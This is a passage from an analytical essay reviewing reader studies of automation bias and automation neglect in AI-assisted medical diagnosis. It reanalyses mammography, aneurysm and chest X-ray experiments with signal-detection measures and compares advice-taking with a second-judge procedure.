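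According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 "inexperienced" readers had been reading mammograms for five months on average, the 11 "moderately experienced" readers for 13 months, and the five "very experienced" readers for almost 11 years. The middle group was much closer in experience to the beginners than to the experts.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
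|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Catch rate (H), at least | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| d′, at least | about 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c, at most | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first two rows come from Dratsch and colleagues. The other four are recalculated from those accuracies by treating each suggested category as an output that the reader accepts or rejects.

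When the suggestion is right, choosing any other category is a needless rejection, so F is 100% minus the accuracy. When the suggestion is wrong, a reader who gives the right category must have rejected it. But if the AI suggests 4 for a mammogram that belongs in 2, a radiologist who writes 3 has also rejected the suggestion, yet counts as incorrect. The published accuracies don't distinguish her from a colleague who wrote 4, so the catch rates in the table are minimums. A higher H raises d′ and lowers c, so the d′ values are also minimums and the c values are maximums.

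The true values could be much higher. If a quarter of each group's incorrect answers to wrong suggestions were rejections of this kind, the three d′ values would be about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2. So the inexperienced readers may have had some discernment, even though their minimum value is what someone would get by rejecting a fifth of the suggestions at random.

However, the share of errors that readers both rejected and corrected is exact, and it is more than twice as high among the very experienced readers as among the inexperienced. The very experienced readers also made slightly fewer needless rejections, so blanket skepticism can't explain their higher share. The gap of 26 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, estimated from the spread of scores among readers, so it probably doesn't depend on which readers took part. It may depend on the cases, because every reader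 saw the same 12 errors.

The radiologists trusted the system more than its record justified. Inexperienced readers gave its accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, although only 38 of its 50 suggestions were right. But deferring to it was not foolish, given how they performed. Copying every suggestion in the 40-case test would have produced the right answer 70% of the time. If the accuracies in the table apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in that test, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so only the very experienced did better than copying, and only slightly.

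### What an unaided reading would have shown

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the society that publishes the journal, describes experienced readers' accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong. The two figures come from different mammograms, so they are not the before-and-after comparison that this wording suggests. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have radiologists read any of the mammograms without an AI suggestion.

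Without knowing how accurate the readers would have been on their own, we can explain the same results in very different ways. If the inexperienced readers would have categorized half the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have managed 80% alone, right suggestions didn't help and wrong ones lowered their accuracy by 60 points. And if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were so hard that these readers would have got only 20% of them right anyway, the wrong suggestions did no harm. The last explanation is hard to believe, but the accuracies alone don't rule it out.

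The same gap makes it hard to tell whether the experts did better because they resisted the advice more or because they knew the right category more often. It also affects how to interpret the nearly equal rates of needless rejection. An expert who accepts a correct suggestion may already have thought the same, while a beginner may accept it because she has no view of her own.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI and then with it. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. For some cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation only after recording their own judgment. In 61 of 180 such readings with a shifted recommendation, or 34%, the radiologist gave up a correct first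 judgment and moved towards the wrong advice. Wrong suggestions therefore do cause errors that would not otherwise have happened.

When the AI's recommendation came first, readers followed the shifted advice in 36% of readings. The least experienced readers followed it in 25 of 60 readings (42%) and the most experienced in 18 of 60 (30%), but there were only two readers at each level.

Neither experiment shows how often radiologists make mistakes in a working clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These conditions could have raised or lowered the number of mistakes. Readers who see that many errors have more chances to become suspicious, but people may also take less care when no patient can be harmed.

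### False marks on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did measure how readers performed without AI. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. At the Technical University of Munich, nine readers looked for aneurysms on 20 scans, using commercial software that marks suspicious spots. Three were residents with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

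Each reader saw every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In each session half the scans had marks, so the order of the sessions couldn't favor either condition. Ten scans contained a false mark on a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Each group had three readers, so there were 30 readings of false marks per group.

The study's conditions encouraged the readers to trust the software. Before starting, they saw five examples in which it was right, and the researchers told them to look at its marks before examining the scan themselves.

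| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falsely marked spots (30 readings)** | | | |
| Sure there is no aneurysm, without AI | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Sure there is no aneurysm, with AI | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| No follow-up recommended, without AI | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| No follow-up recommended, with AI | 8 | 18 | 21 |
| **Real aneurysms** | | | |
| Found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
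| Found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The main measure was a four-point rating from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". False marks clearly raised the inexperienced readers' ratings. The smaller change among moderately experienced readers could easily be due to chance, and the very experienced readers were as likely to dismiss the spot with the mark as without it. The follow-up recommendations show the same pattern. Inexperienced readers asked for a further MRI scan in 21 of the 30 readings with a false mark, compared with 9 for the same spots unaided.

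All three groups dismissed these spots about equally often when they read the scans without marks. So the experts' advantage on false marks can't simply come from more accurate unaided answers about those spots. But the groups may have reached the same answer for different reasons. The residents found only 69% of the real aneurysms by themselves, so they may have "dismissed" some vessel loops because they never noticed them. When the software pointed one out, they had to decide whether it was an aneurysm, which takes knowledge they hadn't yet acquired. An experienced neuroradiologist has probably seen many such loops and has a reason to reject the mark.

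With AI, the very experienced readers still found 97% of the aneurysms, missing one in 36 readings, so they were not rejecting marks wholesale either. They recommended no follow-up for 70% of the false marks. They also read faster with the software, taking about two minutes per scan instead of two and a half.

Following the software both helped and hurt the residents' readings. Their clinical sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their clinical specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance in so small a sample. A department might well accept that trade-off on scans like these, but it looks worse in a screening program, where few people have the disease. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients had an aneurysm, typical software would raise false alarms on about 16% of all scans and true alarms on less than 2%.

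Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal repercussions. A follow-up recommendation from such a reader reflects a low threshold for acting and is little evidence of whether she can recognize a false mark.

The very experienced group had only three people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The answer key may also have overstated this group's accuracy. Two senior neuroradiologists produced it from the same kind of images, and only one patient had undergone the more definitive test, an X-ray with contrast dye in the arteries. Readers with similar training would tend to agree with them, including in any mistakes. The most senior participant agreed with the key on every scan when reading without AI.

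### Cancers that the software missed

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of false marks but not of missed aneurysms. Many of their readers assumed that commercial software was set to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when software overlooks something. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit. The software scored each suspicious area up to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10.

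Of the 60 women, 40 had cancer and 20 did not. The software had marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It had also marked 14 of the healthy women and left the other 6 unmarked. The readers had to decide which women to recall for further tests.

The readers' median clinical sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader went from recalling about ten of these women to between five and six. But median clinical specificity on the 14 healthy women with false marks rose from 21% to 39%, meaning the readers recalled fewer of these women with the software's wrong marks than without the software.

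Readers' catch rate for the software's missed cancers fell by 32 percentage points when they used it, but their catch rate for all its errors fell by only about 7 points. With the software, they went against it on 39% of its missed cancers and 39% of its false marks. Without it, their decisions would have contradicted it on 71% of the missed cancers and 21% of the false marks, or 46% overall. The typical reader thus avoided about 13 of the software's 28 errors when working alone and about 11 when working with it. These errors are not equally important, however, since missing a cancer is usually far worse than recalling a healthy woman. Readers' d′ for AI errors remains unknown because the published results don't report how often they wrongly rejected the software's correct marks and all-clears.

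### Did they follow the software or just recall fewer women?

Taib and colleagues interpret their results as automation bias. The fall in clinical sensitivity fits that interpretation, since readers became less likely to report cancers that the software had not marked. But they also recalled fewer healthy women, whereas following the software's false marks would have led them to recall more.

Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That would lower recalls among women with and without cancer, and recalls did fall in both groups. The signal here is cancer, not an AI error, so the threshold is how strong the evidence of cancer must be before a reader recalls a woman.

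The function z lets us compare the two explanations. If a reader only raises her threshold for recall, z of her recall rate falls by the same amount for women with cancer and for healthy women. If she only follows the software, it falls for cases the software left unmarked and rises for cases it marked. The average of the two changes therefore measures the shift in her threshold, and half the difference between them measures how much she follows the software.

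For comparison, the table applies the same calculation to data from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). In that study, radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI and later with made-up AI results, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The made-up results were wrong for 12 patients, and the analysis included five radiologists. The table uses the sessions in which the supposed AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" and the radiologists believed this verdict would be kept in the record.

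| | Taib and colleagues | Bernstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers: recalled or followed up without AI | 71% | 97% |
| Missed cancers: recalled or followed up with AI | 39% | 67% |
| False alarms: recalled or followed up without AI | 79% | 51% |
| False alarms: recalled or followed up with AI | 61% | 86% |
| General shift in readiness to act | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Pull of the AI's verdict | 0.2 | 1.3 |

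The two experiments had nearly opposite results. The radiologists reading chest X-rays moved towards the AI's verdict whether it was positive or negative, which is a clear case of automation bias. The mammogram readers mostly recalled fewer women of both kinds, with a small additional pull towards the software. This calculation assumes bell curves of equal spread and uses group figures from a handful of cases, so an estimated pull of 0.2 is consistent with either no pull or a moderate one.

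On the numbers alone, a general shift explains Taib and colleagues' result better than the idea that readers followed the software's marks. But the software may have caused the shift. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper published in July 2026, describes a healthy woman whose mammogram carried three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read the mammogram unaided, and two did so with the software. The researchers counted the software's result as a false positive because it displayed a mark. A reader could just as sensibly have taken a score of 35 as a sign that the area was probably harmless.

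*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), another reader study, makes that interpretation more plausible. The study used software from the same company, which also displayed marks scoring 10 or higher, but it set the cut-off for a positive reading at 40 because an earlier study had found that this matched the clinical specificity of an average screening radiologist. By that standard, all three marks on the healthy woman's mammogram would have counted as advice not to recall her.

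Three radiologists in that study read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Their clinical sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their clinical specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Of the 174 readings that changed, 168 went from suspicious to not suspicious and 6 went the other way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the software nudged the readers towards its own balance between missing cancers and raising false alarms.

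The readers withdrew their suspicions selectively. Two-thirds of the withdrawn readings concerned healthy women, who made up only 28% of those the radiologists had flagged without AI. By the same calculation as before, d′ for cancer rose from 1.3 to 1.8, and the threshold for recall also rose. Across right and wrong advice together, following the scores made these radiologists better at telling who had cancer, though they missed some cancers that they had previously found. Taib and colleagues' 28 errors cover only the cases in which following the AI does worst.

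So the two explanations for their result may overlap. The readers may have become less ready to recall women because they were following the software, but going by its scores rather than by whether it had made a mark. One could test this by checking whether recalls fell most for healthy women whose marks had low scores and rose for those whose marks had high scores.

### The eyes, the order and the case mix

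The eye tracking suggests that readers searched the images a little less, which they might not have done if they had only demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman. When the software missed a cancer, their eyes came to rest on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. When it falsely marked a healthy woman's images, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues explain in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) that visual search changed only where the software was wrong. Boredom with a familiar set of images would presumably have affected the other cases too.

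However, these changes are only about 6% and 4%, which is small compared with a halving of the recall rate for missed cancers. A reader can also look straight at a tumour and decide it is harmless. The eye data therefore give some support to the idea that readers searched less thoroughly when the software flagged nothing, but they can't show that this caused most of the misses.

A more basic problem is that every reader worked first without AI and then with it. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading. The readers might have remembered some images, or become stricter about whom they recalled after recalling so many women in the first round.

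Order is unlikely to explain everything. Bernstein and colleagues also put the unaided session first, and their radiologists became more willing to order follow-up scans for healthy patients whom the AI had called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which used two separate groups of readers so that nobody read the same mammograms twice. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers with the software reported the cancer, compared with 46% of those without. This drop is close to the one Taib and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why their readers also recalled fewer healthy women.

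The test also had a far higher cancer rate than normal screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, whereas Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, puts the figure at about 0.4% in a North American screening population (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Wolfe adds that readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes rarer.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' results suggest that the proportion of cancers in a test can strongly affect how radiologists read. The radiologists who originally read the same 758 mammograms in routine screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. In the test, where half the women had cancer, sensitivity without AI was 81% and specificity was 67%. The original readers were different people and could consult earlier images, but the high proportion of cancers probably contributed to such a large change, because readers who keep finding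 cancer start to expect it.

Both of Taib and colleagues' rounds had the same unusual mix of cases, so the mix can't by itself explain why recalls fell between them. If anything, readers who had noticed how many women had cancer should have recalled more in the second round. But the mix does affect the size of the change. Without AI, the readers recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the software had marked, a rate no screening program could tolerate, so they had plenty of room to cut back. In routine work they would start from a much stricter threshold and would probably find fewer than 71% of these difficult cancers unaided. They would then have fewer correct recalls to drop when the software marked nothing. On the other hand, Taib and colleagues describe these ten readers as having limited experience with AI, and readers who had used reliable software for years might trust it more when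 it marked nothing.

### False marks and silence

Experienced readers coped better with software that reported too much than with software that reported too little. In Munich, false marks did not sway the very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far readers moved towards overly suspicious suggestions, and the average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Taib and colleagues' readers recalled fewer of the falsely marked women with the software than without it, but they missed many more of the cancers it left unmarked.

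Clauser, a Vienna radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, sees the same contrast and warns that even experienced radiologists may fail to notice when software they are used to starts performing worse. A likely explanation is that an expert can look at a marked spot, recognize a vessel loop or a harmless shadow, and overrule the software within seconds. To check for anything the software failed to mark, she has to search the whole image as she would without it.

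Doing that on every case would also cancel much of the software's benefit. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This is efficient when the software has marked the right area, but if it has missed the cancer, the tumour is in the part of the image that radiologists now spend less time on.

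The contrast should not be exaggerated. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment recalled 61% of the healthy women whom the software had marked. Taib and colleagues still advise software makers to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, and Hall writes in a summary that the readers maintained good clinical specificity. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. All of Taib and colleagues' readers were qualified screeners, so their experiment can't show whether beginners would have missed even more.

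The evidence on experts also comes from small samples. The "very experienced" groups in Cologne and Munich had a total of eight members, Taib and colleagues tested ten readers, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested only three. A hospital that tested its senior radiologists with false marks alone could reasonably conclude that they were safe from automation bias, but the test would not show how they respond when the software marks nothing. The test should also include disease that the software has missed.

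## When experts override correct advice

A reviewer who ignores AI advice avoids its mistakes but gains nothing when it is right. Automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, means giving an automated suggestion less weight than it deserves. It is easy to overlook because a doctor who overrules correct advice usually believes she has caught an error.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI

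In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, such as a 40% chance of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may mean pneumonia. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would treat or follow up. The main results cover airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

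In the experiment, radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert had used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI did not have. Most participants saw each patient once, but 68 read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, a comparison the Cologne mammogram study lacked.

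Few findings on a chest X-ray have a definitive test, so the answer key came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who rated every patient without AI. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability ratings was above 50%. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting disease when measured against this key, and was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have reached 0.88.

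Yet the AI did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were 0.226 away from the correct answer (1 if the finding was present, 0 if it was absent). Clinical history reduced this distance by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's probabilities increased it by 0.003, less than the standard error.

The radiologists did take the AI into account, because the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see its output. They had studied 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because they were as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for the hospital.

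Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident that the X-ray was clear. Extra evidence never makes people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly, so the losses point to mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's reading with their own.

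### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To identify those mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people change their minds. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears when the disease is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each part can then have its own weight:

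log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log odds from her own reading

The d in this formula is a weight, unrelated to d′. An expert who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which is automation neglect, and if b is larger, she shows automation bias.

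The likelihood ratio must also account for what the radiologist already knows. She and the AI are looking at the same image, so a shadow that makes her suspect disease may also make the AI more likely to report it. The correct ratio compares diseased and healthy patients whose X-rays look the same to her. A radiologist who forgets this compares all diseased patients with all healthy ones, as if the AI's assessment were independent of hers. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect.

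In an invented example, 15% of all patients have a disease. A radiologist thinks that one patient has a 20% chance of it, and the AI says 40%. Compared with the 15% average, the AI's 40% looks alarming, with a likelihood ratio of 3.8. But suppose that of 100 X-rays she would rate at 20%, 20 show the disease. The AI gives about 40% to 4 of the 20 diseased patients and to 24 of the 80 healthy ones, because it reacts to the same faint shadow that she noticed. It rates most of the other diseased patients higher. Of the 28 patients with a 40% from the AI, only 4 have the disease, or 14%. Among patients she rates at 20%, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.67, and the AI's output should make her less worried.

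| How she combines the two readings | Likelihood ratio she uses | b | d | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| With automation neglect only | 0.67 | 0.26 | 1 | 18% |
| Treating the AI as independent | 3.8 | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| With both mistakes | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 29% |

Automation neglect alone moves her in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person with only this fault and a d of 1 never makes a worse decision because of the AI. Treating the AI as independent can move her in the wrong direction. The last row uses the weights they estimated from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients twice. A model that included both mistakes fitted those readings far better than one with automation neglect alone.

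In this example the two mistakes partly cancel. Judging by the participants' decisions, a typical radiologist considers a needless follow-up half as bad as a missed finding, so she should order a follow-up when the probability is above one in three. Her estimate is 29%, so she correctly decides against one. If a training course persuaded her to give the AI full weight but taught her nothing about overlapping evidence, her estimate would rise to 49% and she would order a needless follow-up.

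Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy. These radiologists moved about 60% further towards the AI than the others did, but they were no more accurate. The evidence for this shift is weak, because a joint test of the bonus's effects on distance from the AI was not significant.

Automation neglect does harm when the AI is confident. Suppose the same radiologist estimates a 40% chance of disease in another patient and the AI estimates 5%. With the estimated weights, she lowers her estimate only to 34%, still just high enough for her to recommend a follow-up. If the patient is healthy, the radiologist has overridden correct advice.

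The experiment's readings fall into three groups, according to which of these situations applied. In about a quarter of them, the radiologists should have moved in the right direction without going too far, despite their mistakes, and the AI reduced their distance from the correct answer by 0.095. In just over half, a radiologist who treated the AI as independent would have overrated its evidence, and the distance grew by 0.032. In the remaining 22.5%, that radiologist would have moved the wrong way, as in the first example, and the distance grew by 0.042. Weighted by how common the situations were, the three effects average almost zero.

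*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it conflicted with their first diagnosis. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyzes the chest X-ray data, found that confident AI advice moved radiologists most when it contradicted a strong opinion. These findings can both be true, because a radiologist can move toward the AI's estimate without changing her decision. With the estimated weights, a radiologist whose own estimate is 5% moves to 17% after seeing an AI estimate of 90%, but she still won't recommend a follow-up.

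### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues next ask who should decide each case if radiologists keep making these mistakes. In their plan, the AI reads every X-ray first, and the probability it assigns determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so pairing them with it is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy.

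Radiologists working with the AI rarely did better than both the AI alone and radiologists alone. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists read better with its help than without, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, and they did best without seeing its output. The best plan for airspace opacity therefore assigns few cases to a radiologist working with the AI. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI handles almost every case alone. If the cost is very high, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI.

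This result is specific to how these radiologists used advice. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would have sent them many more cases with the AI's output attached. The plan also has nobody to catch errors in the cases the AI decides alone, and radiologists might read differently if they knew only the uncertain cases reached them.

The AI's ranking also depends on the answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues scored everyone against the consensus of the other participants, instead of the five Mount Sinai specialists, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to the 43rd. Neither key is certain to be correct, because the members of either group may share mistakes. If the participants' consensus is closer to the truth, a typical radiologist had less reason to defer to the AI and lost less accuracy by neglecting its advice. The advice failed to help radiologists under either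 key, and it made them slightly less accurate when they were scored against the participants' consensus.

### When people disagree with the AI

CheXpert's outputs were probabilities, so one can't sort them into right and wrong to calculate a catch rate. Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets that do allow this, containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Only 150 were doctors, who made about 30% of the decisions. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists judged growths in the bowel. The others were mostly laypeople judging things like hotel reviews, news headlines and possible deepfakes. The pooled results therefore reflect people in general more than experts.

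People who disagreed with the AI accepted only 34% of its correct advice but rejected 80% of its wrong advice. Berger and colleagues compared them with a second person who had judged the same case without seeing any advice. This second judge agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

The table adds scores for the second judges, also calculated from pooled rates, and for someone who always follows the AI. The last row covers the 34 of every 100 cases that were disputed. The AI was right in 21 of those 34.

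| Cases of disagreement only | Person who sees the advice | Independent second judge | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| d′ | 0.4 | 0.5 | no value |
| c | −0.6 | 0.3 | no value |
| Right decisions (of 34) | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

The two groups have almost the same weak discernment, but they lean in opposite directions. The second judges never saw any AI advice, so their c does not describe an attitude to it. Their c is positive because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, so a fresh opinion often repeats the AI's error.

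The second judges' advantage comes almost entirely from siding with the AI more often. A person with the advice-takers' d′ and the second judges' c would make 20.7 right decisions in the 34 disputed cases, compared with 21.0 for the second judges. Always following the AI would have done just as well.

Berger and colleagues blame both poor discernment and too little reliance on the AI, in proportions that vary by task. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped even without better discernment. On book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 88% to 84%, and their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so only much better discernment would have helped. In four of the ten datasets, people gave no judgment before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated how often they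 switched by comparing groups with and without AI.

A simple count of overrides can make reviewers look worse than they are. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so random overrides would have rejected correct advice three-quarters of the time. The participants rejected 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. They showed a little discernment and tended to accept the AI's advice.

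### A second judge instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose replacing advice with a second judge, in a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides the case.

Their formulas show when it should work. Let p be a person's accuracy and q the AI's, and let H and F cover only the cases of disagreement. A person who receives advice has an accuracy of

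pq + p(1 − q)H + (1 − p)q(1 − F)

In the first term both are right and the person keeps her answer. In the second, she is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third she is wrong but accepts right advice. When a second judge with the same accuracy p settles disagreements, p replaces both H and 1 − F:

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With the H and F of the advice-takers above, advice gives an accuracy of 75%. The second formula gives 83%, which is better than the AI alone, but it assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's and to each other's. If errors overlap as in the real data, where the second judge agrees with the AI 71% of the time when the AI is right and opposes it 47% of the time when the AI is wrong, accuracy is only about 80%. That is no better than the AI alone, but still better than advice.

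The procedure beat advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It requires a second opinion in 20% to 49% of cases. The table gives the results for doctors, and its last column shows the percentage of cases needing a second opinion divided by the gain.

| | Gain over advice (percentage points) | Second opinions per 100 cases | Second opinions per extra right decision |
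|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, melanoma or harmless mole | 3.3 | 33 | 10 |
| Dermatologists, whether to take a biopsy | 4.7 | 35 | 7 |
| Expert endoscopists | 2.2 | 20 | 9 |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 1.1 | 25 | 22 |

The gains for the biopsy decisions and the less experienced endoscopists could be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on how good the second judge is. A first judge of middling accuracy gained 9.7 points over taking advice when the second judge was strong, but lost 3.3 points when the second judge was weak. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior staff for the disputed cases. On hotel reviews, where people were barely more accurate than chance, the procedure did 6 points worse than advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy.

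Berger and colleagues only simulated this procedure, by pairing judgments that people had already made alone. A tiebreaker in a hospital would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might change how they read the case.

The procedure also lets more AI errors through. Compared with advice, it produced the right answer 10.4 points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. If a department reviews AI output mainly to stop dangerous errors, adopting this procedure could improve its overall accuracy while letting more of those errors through.

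### An AI tool and a familiar test

An expert might reject advice because of its content or because it comes from an AI. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) separates the two by comparing an AI tool with a familiar test of the same stated accuracy. The participants were 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read descriptions of six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each one, the physician estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, received a result and estimated again.

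For 193 physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory's finding from the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that the result had 80% clinical sensitivity and 60% clinical specificity, and they chose at random whether it was positive or negative.

Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, and by 41% less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points for most of the patients, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick.

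They went wrong with negative results. At the stated accuracy, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. It is three times as common in uninfected patients as in infected ones (60% against 20%), while a positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%). The table shows how each result affects a physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection, using the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated for each whole group.

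| Estimate after the result, starting from 50% | Correct | Dipstick group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The AI group moved 15 points in either direction, as if both results were equally informative. Danish physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out an infection, and Huang and colleagues think the AI group had no such rule to fall back on. The accuracy figures alone did not lead the group to weigh the two results differently. The error also affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

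Some of this caution may be justified. The AI tool drew on the patient's records, and the physicians had already read about the patient's age, symptoms and other illnesses. Advice that partly repeats what a physician already knows deserves less weight than a new urine test, even if the two are equally accurate on their own.

The second part of the experiment makes that defence less convincing. The physicians now saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told about half of them that the AI had already used the dipstick, which made the separate dipstick result redundant, and told the rest that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, so the physicians who knew about the overlap counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists had. Since they ignored an overlap they had been told about, physicians probably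 hadn't allowed for a subtler one unprompted. For low-risk patients with a positive AI result, adding the redundant positive dipstick nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

Since the patients were invented and the results random, no result was right or wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much weight physicians gave the AI, not their discernment. The physicians were also encountering a fictional tool for the first time, and experience with a real one could change their response.

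### Private information and accountability

Experts can have good reasons to override an AI. They may have information it lacks, and unlike the software, they have to answer for the result.

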